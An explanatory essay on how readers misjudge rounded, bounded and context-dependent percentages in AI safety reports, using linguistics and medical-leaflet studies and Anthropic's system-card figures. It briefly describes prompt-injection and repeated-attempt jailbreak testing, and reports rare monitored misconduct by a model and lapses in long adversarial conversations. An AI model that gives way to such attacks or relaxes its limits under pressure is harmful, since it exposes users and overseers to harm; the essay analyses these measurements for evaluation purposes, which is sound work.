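
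These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the reader were 90% sure that the developer was being exact, the probability that the rate is 99.0% after seeing "99" would rise from 58% to 89%. The example also uses only three possible rates, but ten rates with one decimal place round to 99%, from 98.5% to 99.4%. Including all ten would lower the probability of exactly 99.0% to 37%.

Some of the simplifications are less realistic. A rounding developer in this example sometimes prints "98.6" when the true rate is 99.4%, because both round to 99, which no real developer would do. The example also leaves out "99.0" as something the developer could print. If it were added at a cost of 1, the reader would assign a 56% probability to a true rate of exactly 99.0% after seeing either "99.0" or "99", although anyone who has learned about significant figures would take "99.0" as more precise.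 The developer in the example also has nothing to gain from a flattering number, while a real one might round 98.6% up to 99% because it looks better.

Kao and colleagues tested the full model on 120 people in the United States. Participants read short scenes in which someone said that a kettle, watch or laptop had cost an amount such as $1,000 or $1,001, then rated how likely various actual prices were. They favored the exact price significantly less when the stated number was round than when it was not. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.968 with the average ratings.

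That correlation is weaker evidence about rounding, because Kao and colleagues fitted the model's cost parameter for sharp numbers to the same ratings, and almost any value from 1.1 to 3.7 times the cost of a round number fitted about equally well overall. The better evidence is that a version of the model with equal costs failed to reproduce the difference between round and sharp numbers. But a model can match people's answers without matching how they think. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* reports that literal meanings and prior expectations predicted people's answers at least as well as a rational speech act model in simple online games where a listener guesses which object a word refers to, though those games did not involve numbers.

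### Readers know about rounding but seldom allow for it

The newest experiments suggest that people rarely complete the inference. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, first asked 420 Americans whether a speaker's words were "a reasonable description" of a fact. For example, the speaker said there were 30 marbles in a bowl when there were 33. People accepted such near misses more often when the speaker had used a round number like 30 than a sharp one like 32, so they evidently knew that speakers round.

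Katzir and Ariel then tested what people understood the speaker to be saying. They asked 236 people whether a speaker who said "There are 30 marbles" meant that there were 27–33 marbles. They asked another 234 whether the speaker meant that there were "close to 30". Some sentences included "exactly" or "about" for comparison.

| What the speaker said | Accepted "27–33" or a similar range | Accepted "close to 30" or similar |
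|---|---|---|
| "exactly 30" or similar | 6% | 21% |
| "30" or similar | 10% | 37% |
| "about 30" or similar | 86% | 87% |

The percentages combine round and sharp numbers because the two gave nearly the same results. People read a plain "30" much more like "exactly 30" than "about 30". The 10% may be too low, since practice trials had taught that group to reject a range after "exactly". Most people in the other group, which had no practice trials, still rejected "close to".

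In the last experiment, another 420 people judged whether the speaker was right. Only 15% accepted a number that was off by three. When the true count was lower than the speaker had said, people accepted round numbers slightly more often than sharp ones, but still rejected most of them.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Kao and colleagues. Kao and colleagues let people spread their ratings over several prices, which can reveal a small doubt that a yes-or-no question hides. They also used prices rather than counts of objects. Katzir and Ariel point out that people may be more willing to approximate measured quantities than counts, citing an experiment by Andrea Beltrama and Florian Schwarz in which 35% to 45% of participants accepted a figure like 200 as right when the true value was 207.06.

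None of these studies used percentages. A refusal rate comes from counting responses, but like a measurement it can have any number of decimal places, so the share of readers who allow for rounding might be closer to 40% than to 15%. Both figures are below half, so if a developer rounds 98.6% to 99%, most readers probably won't realize that the failure rate could be 1.4%.

The reader's impression of the writer may matter too. In *Imprecise personae*, participants matched descriptions such as "The price is $200" to pictures. They interpreted the numbers more precisely when the speaker seemed "Nerdy" than when he or she seemed "Chill". A long technical report full of tables presumably encourages the more precise reading.

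### Precise numbers make a source seem more confident

In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people seem more certain when they give precise numbers. In their first experiment, 187 undergraduates read people's numerical answers to ten questions and judged how confident each person was. An answer might be "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The students judged people to be more confident when their answers had more significant digits.

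In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products in a game modeled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some precise ($63), and preferred to take advice in later rounds from the people who had given precise numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that this preference measures how confident an adviser appears, not how much the adviser knows. Both accounts report the direction of these effects but not their size, so they don't show how much two decimal places would impress the reader of a system card.

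Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012) that people expected an estimate to be more accurate when it came in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt that the source was being cooperative. A reader who distrusts AI companies may therefore not take extra decimal places in a developer's figures as a sign of accuracy.

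Precision also affects what people think of a speaker's character. *Context, precision, and social perception* (Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, 2022) reports two experiments comparing speakers who said "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" or "fifty minutes". The choice between a precise and an approximate form changed how people rated speakers on status, solidarity (roughly, how likable they seemed) and anti-solidarity (roughly, how pedantic). The effects depended on the setting of the conversation, and those of the plain round number varied most. The same precise figure may therefore make a different impression in a technical report than in a chat.

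Readers have some reason to trust people who give precise numbers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. Precision also revealed something about the estimators' confidence that their own confidence ratings did not. But *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may not take precision as a sign of expertise if it seems unwarranted.

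### What the decimals in "99.53%" describe

The decimals in a test score come from division, so they don't reflect confidence the way the precision of a guess does. A model that gave 212 harmless responses to 213 prompts would score 99.53%, and so would one that gave 9,953 to 10,000. The margin of ± 0.08% on Anthropic's score suggests that the test involved thousands of responses. The second decimal place therefore reflects something real about the test, although the margin is eight times the size of one 0.01 step.

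Two decimal places are far too precise for a claim about real use. Without the claude.ai system prompt, the same model scored almost 5 points lower, which is almost 500 times the smallest difference that two decimal places can show. Anthropic also notes that its earlier models' scores differ from those in previous system cards because of routine updates to the evaluations.

A reader who sees "99.53%" may still infer that Anthropic knows to within a hundredth of a percent how often Claude will respond safely to the public. The experiments on confidence make this mistake plausible because they showed that people trust a precise source more, but none tested whether people apply a precise test result to other situations. The margin of error may not help, because Krifka points out that giving a margin is itself a mark of high precision.

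Developers could avoid this false impression by rounding to whole percentages, but near 100% that would hide real differences between models, as Anthropic's results for four models with the claude.ai setup show.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Failure rate | Rounded to a whole percentage | Rounded to one decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.54% | 0.46% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.53% | 0.47% | 100% | 99.5% |
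| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 0.80% | 99% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.54% | 1.46% | 99% | 98.5% |

In whole percentages, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would look identical, although Opus 5 failed 1.8 times as often. The two Fable models would appear never to have failed. That would be a worse misreading than the one rounding was meant to prevent, and readers could not correct it from the table. One decimal place would still separate Opus 5 from Sonnet 5 and show that both Fable models sometimes failed. It would hide only the difference of 0.01 between the Fable models, which is too small to mean anything.

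A contributor to *Confidence confusion*, a LessWrong forum discussion, described a similar dilemma about estimates. With most audiences, "31.5%" misleads people about the writer's confidence, and "30%" misleads them about the writer's best estimate. The contributor thought that "31.5% +- 2.5%" could work for technical readers. For a safety test with rare failures, false confidence is easier to fix, because the developer can correct it with a sentence about what the test covered, but readers can't recover a digit that the developer left out.

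Rounding to one decimal place can still hide failures. In Anthropic's child-safety test, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful prompts through the API and 99.98% with the claude.ai setup. Both scores round to 100% as whole numbers. To one decimal place they become 99.9% and 100.0%, so the claude.ai setup still appears to have had no failures. Readers need the second decimal place to see that the failure rates were 0.10% and 0.02%. The margins of error, ± 0.15% and ± 0.05%, are larger than these failure rates, so a reader who concludes that the claude.ai setup is five times safer for children is reading too much into the scores.

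## "Below 1%", "up to" and other stated limits

Developers sometimes print a limit instead of a result. If a model gave harmful responses to 0.3% of test prompts, its developer could print "0.3%" or "below 1%", and both would be true. Taken literally, "below 1%" in a test with 10,000 prompts allows anywhere from 0 to 99 harmful responses. "At most 1%" and "up to 1%" also allow exactly 100.

People usually interpret a stated limit as a narrower range than it literally allows. Someone who hears that John's birthplace has more than 1,000 inhabitants will probably picture a place with a few thousand people, because they add an upper limit that the speaker never stated. They will not guess London, although the sentence would be true of London. In the same way, a reader of "below 1%" may add a lower limit.

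### How people infer the missing limit

Cummins and colleagues proposed that people infer an upper limit from "more than 1,000" by considering what else the speaker could have said, but that they consider only numbers at least as round as the one they heard. "More than 2,000" is a natural alternative, so a speaker who avoids it seems to be ruling it out. "More than 1,001" is not, because it takes more effort and adds almost no information. Linguists had long thought that modified numerals did not produce this kind of inference. If hearers considered every larger number, they would conclude from "John has more than three children" that he has exactly four, because the speaker did not say "more than four", and nobody concludes that.

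An online experiment tested this with 1,200 people. Each person read one sentence from a newspaper saying that "more than" or "at least" 93, 100 or 110 people had attended a public meeting on a highway project, and then estimated the attendance. Some gave a range and others a single number.

| The newspaper's wording | Median range | Median single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 100 to 149 | 110 |
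| More than 110 | 110 to 127.5 | 112 |
| More than 93 | 93 to 100 | 94 |
| At least 100 | 100 to 125 | 101 |
| At least 110 | 110 to 125 | 110 |
| At least 93 | 93 to 100 | 93 |

People put the upper end of attendance lower when a newspaper reported "more than 110" than when it reported "more than 100". The most common upper estimate was 150 for "more than 100", 120 for "more than 110" and 100 for "more than 93". Sixty participants explained their answers, and 25 named a number that the newspaper could have used but didn't. One thought the newspaper would have said "more than 150" if attendance had been that high.

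The second experiment tested whether the inference weakens when the speaker has another reason to use the number. Forty-five English speakers read short dialogues, such as one in which someone asks how ticket sales are going and is told, "So far, we've sold fewer than 60 tickets." In another version, the person asking first says they need to sell 60 tickets to cover their costs. Across the six numbers tested (60, 77, 80, 93, 100 and 200), the median best guess for "fewer than" was 10 below the stated number when the number was new to the dialogue and 17 below when the person asking had already used it. For "more than", the difference was not statistically significant.

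The third experiment found the effect for both phrases. Each of 400 people read a single dialogue in which a salesperson asks how many CDs a customer owns. In one version, the salesperson has just said that a storage unit holds 60.

| The customer's answer | Estimates if 60 was new | Estimates if the salesperson had mentioned 60 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 60" | As few as 40, most likely 55 | As few as 27.5, most likely 45 |
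| "More than 60" | As many as 80, most likely 70 | As many as 100, most likely 80 |

A customer who repeats the salesperson's 60 may only be saying whether the CDs will fit, so the hearer learns less about the actual number. People still drew the inference to some extent, tending to choose round numbers like 40 and 100 as the other end of the range. Some people in both versions took "fewer than 60" literally and gave 0 or 1 as the lowest possible number.

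Background knowledge also affects the range readers infer. *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals* (Hesse and Benz, 2020) gives the example of "an exceptionally hot summer", which people interpret using what they know about average and record temperatures. A reader who knows how often earlier models failed a test could similarly narrow down "below 1%".

### Two readings of "below 1%"

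Suppose a system card states that below 1% of a model's responses were harmful, and 1% appears nowhere else in the card. A reader might reason as follows.

1. The developer counted the harmful responses, so it knows the rate.
2. A lower limit would make the model look safer. If "below 0.5%" or "below 0.1%" were true, the developer could have printed it just as easily.
3. It did not, so those statements are probably false.
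4. The rate is therefore close to 1%.

How close to 1% a reader assumes the value is depends on which lower number they consider next. Many people treated 150 as the next step after 100, which suggests that 0.5% would be a natural next step below 1%. A reader who thinks in powers of ten would go down to 0.1% and accept a much wider range. Cummins and colleagues suggest that people may think in powers of ten about the sizes of towns, but they did not test this, and none of their experiments used percentages.

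Suppose the developer had announced that it would release the model only if fewer than 1% of its responses were harmful. The developer would then have a reason to report "below 1%" whether the true rate was 0.9% or 0.02%, so readers would learn only that the model met the requirement.

Often the reader can't be sure which kind of statement it is. The table below shows how much this matters for a reader who starts out thinking that its four ranges are equally likely. One kind of writer always prints the lowest true limit out of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The other kind is reporting a threshold and prints "below 1%" for any rate that passes. The columns show what the reader should believe after seeing "below 1%", depending on how likely the first kind of writer seemed beforehand.

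| True rate | 90% likely to print the lowest limit | 50% likely | 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 8% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 8% | 20% | 24% |
| Below 0.01% | 8% | 20% | 24% |

A reader who is fairly sure that 1% is not a threshold should think the rate is probably at least 0.5%, while one who is fairly sure that it is a threshold learns almost nothing about how far below 1% the rate is. The assumption that the four ranges start out equally likely is arbitrary, but other starting assumptions would produce the same kind of shift.

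Readers may also imagine a threshold that doesn't exist. *Numerical expressions, implicatures and imagined prior context* (Cummins, 2014) describes evidence that people who see a fragment of a conversation guess what came before it and interpret the fragment accordingly. An unusual number makes this more likely. Some participants in the newspaper experiment said "more than 93" sounded strange, and it would be natural only if 93 mattered, for example as the number needed for a valid vote. "Below 1%" is a weaker sign of a threshold, because 1% is a natural threshold but also an ordinary round number.

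### Why "at most" suggests doubt

The reasoning about "below 1%" assumes that the developer knows the exact rate, which some wordings make less plausible. Cummins and Katsos point out that people traditionally assumed phrases like "at most" and "fewer than" could be analyzed by their mathematical properties alone. On that view, "at most four sherries" and "fewer than five sherries" mean the same thing.

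Geurts and Nouwen (2007), in *At Least et al*, told native speakers of Dutch that Beryl had three sherries and asked which other statements followed. All 29 people in one experiment agreed that she had more than two, and 92% agreed that she had fewer than five. But only about half agreed that she had at least three, and in a second experiment with 41 people, only 22% agreed that she had at most four.

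Geurts and Nouwen explain this by proposing that "at most" and "at least" are partly about what is possible. "Beryl had at most four sherries" conveys that she may have had four and did not have more. Someone who knows she had three knows she did not have four, so the sentence is wrong for that person. "Fewer than five" only rules out five or more. The theory also predicts that people will reject "at least three", because it suggests that she may have had more. Half of them accepted it, which is a problem for the theory, though Geurts and Nouwen suggest that other factors influenced the answers.

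Westera and Brasoveanu (2014), in *Ignorance in context*, illustrate the same contrast with a hexagon. Someone who knows basic geometry can acceptably say "a hexagon has more than four sides", but "a hexagon has at least five sides" sounds as if the speaker isn't sure. They also ran an experiment with courtroom dialogues in which a witness said there were "at most 10" or "less than 10" diamonds under a bed. Participants rated how justified the judge was in concluding that she did not know the exact number. "At most" suggested more ignorance than "less than" only when the question was how many diamonds she had seen. "Less than" could suggest ignorance too, and neither phrase suggested much when the lawyer had asked a yes-or-no question.

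Later experiments showed that the result depends on the task. When participants knew how much a speaker knew and judged whether her answer was appropriate, they rated well-informed speakers lower for using "at least" and "at most" but not for using "more than" and "fewer than". When they had to work out what a witness knew from her answer, they inferred about the same amount of ignorance from both pairs of phrases. They again inferred less ignorance when the question was yes-or-no.

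The reader of a system card has to infer what the developer knows from what it has printed. "At most 1% of responses were harmful" could suggest that the developer does not know the exact rate, either because graders left some cases undecided or because the 1% is a statistical upper limit. "Below 1%" may suggest the same to a reader who wants to know how often the model failed. That would weaken the inference that the rate is near 1%, because a developer that does not know the rate could not have printed a smaller limit. A reader who only wants to know whether the model passed has little reason to ask what the developer knew.

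### Choosing a limit to make a point

A writer who knows that a rate is 3% can truthfully call it "over 2%" or "under 5%". The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues have studied how such phrases direct a listener's attention. A forecast of "over 50%" draws attention to reasons why an event might happen, while "under 70%" draws attention to reasons why it might not. Yet the second event could be more likely, for instance if its true chance is 65% and the first event's is 55%. Similarly, "over 2% of responses were harmful" sounds like a warning and "under 5%" sounds like reassurance.

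Phrases with the same literal meaning can also leave different impressions. Linglib's *Evaluative Valence Distinguishes "at most" from "up to"* summarizes two experiments that Claus and Walch published in 2024. Participants judged "the battery lasts at most 100 hours" and "the battery lasts up to 100 hours" true in the same cases, but the two phrases had different framing effects when people evaluated what the sentences described.

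In 2021, Chris Cummins and Michael Franke examined how British universities reported their results in a 2014 national assessment of research, where each university could choose among many true statistics to present itself well. They argue that readers have to take the writer's agenda into account. They also found that universities often did not choose the statistic that would have made the strongest case for them, which makes it harder to infer the facts from a claim.

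A rate reported as "below 1%" may be well below 1%. A developer would usually gain by printing a lower limit if one were true, but it might not bother, or it might prefer a limit that will also hold for next month's data. A reader who concludes that the rate must be near 1% is assuming that the developer looked for the most flattering true statement and found it.

People do adjust their wording to suit a purpose, though. Vinicius Macuch Silva and colleagues asked participants to describe exam results in a way that made them look good or bad, and participants chose different quantifying words (such as "some" and "most") depending on the goal. "Below 1%" sounds better than the exact figure if a developer's rate is 0.9%, but worse if it is 0.2%. If developers choose the wording that flatters them, "below 1%" is therefore more likely to mean a rate near 1%, unless a threshold explains the choice.

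### "Up to 47%" in an advertisement

"Up to" also states a maximum, but a looser one. *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers* reports experiments in English and Greek in which speakers could cancel the limit in "up to" but not the limit in "at most" or "fewer than". For example, "up to 5%, and occasionally more" would be less contradictory than "at most 5%, and occasionally more".

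The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, commissioned a study of what "up to" conveys to shoppers. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) describes interviews with 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the country. Each person saw one of three versions of an advertisement for replacement windows. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, the second left out "up to", and the third kept it and added that the average owner saves about 25%. Interviewers took the advertisement away before asking about it.

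| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the ad promised 47% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said the ad promised up to 47% | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Took the ad to mean that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Mean saving that people expected for users | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

On average, people expected savings of about 37%, somewhat less than the advertisement claimed, and they expected about the same whether or not it said "up to". They were significantly more likely to mention "up to" when it was in the advertisement, so Serena Viswanathan of the FTC slightly overstated the result when she told Today that people "didn't think the words 'up to' qualified the claim at all".

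The note about the average did little better. Of the thirty people who remembered that it mentioned 25%, 43% still took the advertisement to mean that at least half of users would save about 47%. But only 7% of the thirty thought that all or almost all users would save that much, compared with 27% of the others who saw the note.

After the study, the FTC told advertisers they should be able to show that consumers were likely to get the maximum result under normal circumstances. Arnold & Porter's *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012), a law firm's commentary, noted that earlier settlements had required evidence for "all or almost all" consumers and that the FTC had not made clear whether that standard still applied.

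If readers of safety documents behave like these shoppers, many will expect a cut of about 90% when a developer claims to cut harmful responses "by up to 90%". The same habit makes a model look worse when the figure is a failure rate. A reader who takes "up to 5% of requests" as the usual rate will overestimate the problem if the rate is well below 5% on most days.

### "Up to 1 in 10" in medicine leaflets

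European medicine leaflets sort side effects into five groups by how many patients they affect. "Very common" side effects affect more than 1 in 10. The other four labels state only a maximum, which is 1 in 10 for "common", 1 in 100 for "uncommon", 1 in 1,000 for "rare" and 1 in 10,000 for "very rare". A reader who knows all five labels can infer a minimum for each of these except "very rare". A common side effect must affect more than 1 in 100 patients, because otherwise the leaflet would call it uncommon. People made the same inference about "more than 100", but here the regulator has fixed the alternatives in advance.

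*How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence...* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) asked 1,003 adults in England to imagine taking a new drug that could cause either dizziness or kidney failure. The description gave the risk as both a word and a number, such as "common" and "up to 1 in 10".

| Description | Thought they were likely or very likely to be affected |
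|---|---|
| Very common (more than 1 in 10) | 51.9% |
| Common (up to 1 in 10) | 45.0% |
| Uncommon (up to 1 in 100) | 8.1% |
| Rare (up to 1 in 1,000) | 5.8% |
| Very rare (up to 1 in 10,000) | 4.1% |

An average patient has at most a 10% chance of getting a common side effect, yet 45% of people thought they would probably get it. Mistaking the limit for the typical value, as the window shoppers did, can't explain this, because a side effect with a 10% chance is still unlikely.

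The word "common" is probably part of the reason. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. They estimated the risk of a side effect at 34.2% on average when it was described only as "common", and at 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. But it isn't clear that adding a word to a number also makes readers overestimate the risk. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies that compared numbers alone with numbers and words together. One had mixed results and the other found no effect.

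Giving the actual frequency instead of a limit seems to help readers, at least sometimes. The review of leaflet research describes an experiment with 134 people in which exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than ranges for two of four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested whether people could say how many users of a drug experience each of four side effects. Depending on the side effect, between 68.1% and 75.8% of people who saw a table of facts about the drug answered correctly, compared with between 0% and 11.3% of those who saw a standard leaflet. The table and the leaflet differed in more than their use of limits, so the wording may explain only part of that gap.

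### Limits that Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June 2026 announcement of two models, gives several figures as limits. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests, mainly about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to an older model. According to Anthropic, these safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions".

The announcement does not describe 5% as a target or a requirement, which suggests that the actual rate is fairly close to the limit. Anthropic had just admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, so it had a reason to say "less than 1%" if that were true. A reader could reasonably guess a rate between 1% and 5%, but only loosely, because the figure came from early data, and a company that expects the rate to change has a reason to leave some room below the limit. The limit also applies only "on average".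 Fable 5 passes on most requests related to biology and chemistry, so 5% would be far too low a forecast for a biologist.

Later in the announcement, Anthropic reports that "more than 95%" of sessions involve no switch to the older model. This is equivalent to the earlier claim that fewer than 5% of sessions do switch, so it isn't additional evidence. Anthropic gives the first figure when conceding a drawback and the second when telling customers that they will usually get the new model's full performance.

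Anthropic also reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak (one technique that works across many kinds of request) in "over 1,000 hours" of testing. More hours would have been stronger evidence of safety, so a reader can infer that the total was probably below 2,000. Again, nothing in the announcement suggests that 1,000 hours was a requirement.

For certain misconduct by Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's limit was "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", again with no threshold beside it. The next round number down is probably 0.001%, which would put the rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. That inference is weaker than the one about 5% of sessions, because a writer may choose 0.01% to convey that something almost never happens. Anthropic calls some of these cases "rare" and others "very rare", without defining either term. A European medicine leaflet would always use "very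 rare" for a side effect that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients.

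## What the percentage is a percentage of

A medicine leaflet's "1 in 10,000" is a share of patients, while Anthropic's "0.01%" is a share of completions. Statisticians call the set of cases a percentage is calculated over its reference class. Readers who don't know the reference class have to guess it, and research on weather forecasts shows that their guesses vary widely.

### "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow"

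Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, describe a survey of 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. Participants imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and picked the most and least appropriate of three interpretations:

- It will rain in 30% of the region.
- It will rain for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

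When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common choice there was that it would rain "30% of the time". Europeans also chose the meteorologists' meaning as the least appropriate more often than any other. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

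People who had heard such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer (a correlation of 0.2). Misreading the forecast also made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. The average threshold was a 56% chance of rain for those who chose "days" and 51% for those who chose "region".

A survey's answer options affect how many people seem confused. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. Most respondents confused rain at one particular place with rain somewhere in the forecast area. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that longer, more careful wording made the study's other two options more attractive.

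They also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. These patients had assumed a reference class from their own point of view, and he found out only when he eventually asked.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it specifies neither the people nor the period. It recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" instead. Engineers include this kind of information in their definitions. NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* defines reliability as the probability that an item works without failure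 for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions.

"The model is 99% safe" omits what the 99% is a percentage of. A parent might take it to mean 99% of a child's conversations, and a business might take it to mean 99% of its customers. "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" is better, but readers still need to know which requests were used, through which product, and after how many tries.

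### Which requests and which responses count

Developers and researchers choose which requests to call harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. An earlier study had counted every answer to these prompts as a failure and reported failure rates of 31% to 52% without any attempt to trick the models. Anyone who took those percentages as shares of dangerous requests would overestimate the danger.

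By contrast, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. A model could refuse a much larger share of the index's requests than of the 160 prompts without being any safer.

Testers can also leave some responses out of the total. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, scored an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that this score excludes questions the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the others correctly. It scores 60% if refusals are left out and 30% if they are included. The first score better measures what the model knows, while the second better measures how much help a user would get.

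### The same model in different settings

Anthropic's harmless response rates for Fable 5.1, 94.67% through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% on claude.ai, describe the same model but have different reference classes. Fable 5.1 looks less safe than Opus 5 through the API, where it failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts compared with 3.66%, but safer on claude.ai, where it failed on 0.47% compared with 1.46%. The API figures are more relevant to a company that builds on the API without adding safety instructions, and the claude.ai figures to someone choosing a model there.

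The difference between settings can be much larger. SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, all with the same underlying model. On one test of harmful biology tasks, an early configuration without the separate biological safety filters refused 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated configuration that refused 100% with those filters still off, as did every configuration with full production safeguards. Someone could therefore quote either 2.1% or 100% from the same report as "GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate" on that test.

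Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to study what a determined wrongdoer could do, because that person could also run the model without filters. It is less useful to a business that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

Sometimes the model named in a table did not produce most of the responses. Anthropic passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered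 itself. The 9.26% figure is useful to customers whose requests Anthropic would pass on in the same way, but it is very weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists these attacks.

### Single messages and whole conversations

The harmless response rate is a share of single messages. Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, often trying to steer the conversation gradually toward harm. The appropriate response rate is the share of these conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single lapse makes the whole conversation count as a failure.

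| Subject | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% | 100% | 88% |

The API results come from runs without a system prompt. The conversation scores are also much less certain, with a margin of error of 14 points on the 60%.

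Part of the difference between the two columns may come from the model getting worse as a conversation goes on, since Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. But a reader might wrongly attribute the whole difference to this. In the conversations, the simulated user is also more persistent than someone who sends one message, and the graders judge whether the model behaved appropriately, not just whether it facilitated harm. Anthropic warns against comparing conversation scores even between subjects, because each subject has its own grading rules.

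Conversation length alone cannot explain the child-safety gap. If the model failed on 0.1% of messages regardless of what came before, a conversation would need about 174 messages to have a 16% chance of containing a failure. The rest of the gap must come from what the simulated users said, how the model responded to earlier messages, or the grading.

A developer who reads 99.90% as the share of conversations that stay safe will be too confident in the model. Someone who takes 84% to mean that 16% of ordinary conversations about children go wrong will be too worried, because the test used fictional users with harmful aims. The overall single-message score can also make the model look worse than it is, because Anthropic deliberately grades that test conservatively.

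### One attempt and many attempts

People who want harmful help can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent (the result of one does not affect the chance of another), the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The term (1 − p)^K is the probability that all K attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

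| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A person who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed once on average. The chance of succeeding at least once is only about 63%, because some people succeed more than once and others never do.

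Researchers often confuse the share of attempts that succeed with the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve. The term "attack success rate" suggests the first, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the second. One study reported that its new method achieved 89% of the goals and an established method 31%. However, the new method had 392 responses in which to find a success for each goal, and the established method had one. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response to a prompt, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be harmful. The comparison therefore did not establish that the new method was better.

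Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent the 160 prompts to an older model 50 times each, using no other attack technique except adjusting the model's settings to make its answers vary widely. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per prompt, though it used a different grader.

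#### Why the formula can be badly wrong

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when attackers adapt. Suppose attackers try each of 100 harmful requests 100 times, with an overall success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request has a 1% chance of working each time, about 63 of them will work at least once. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, only that one will work, however often the attackers try.

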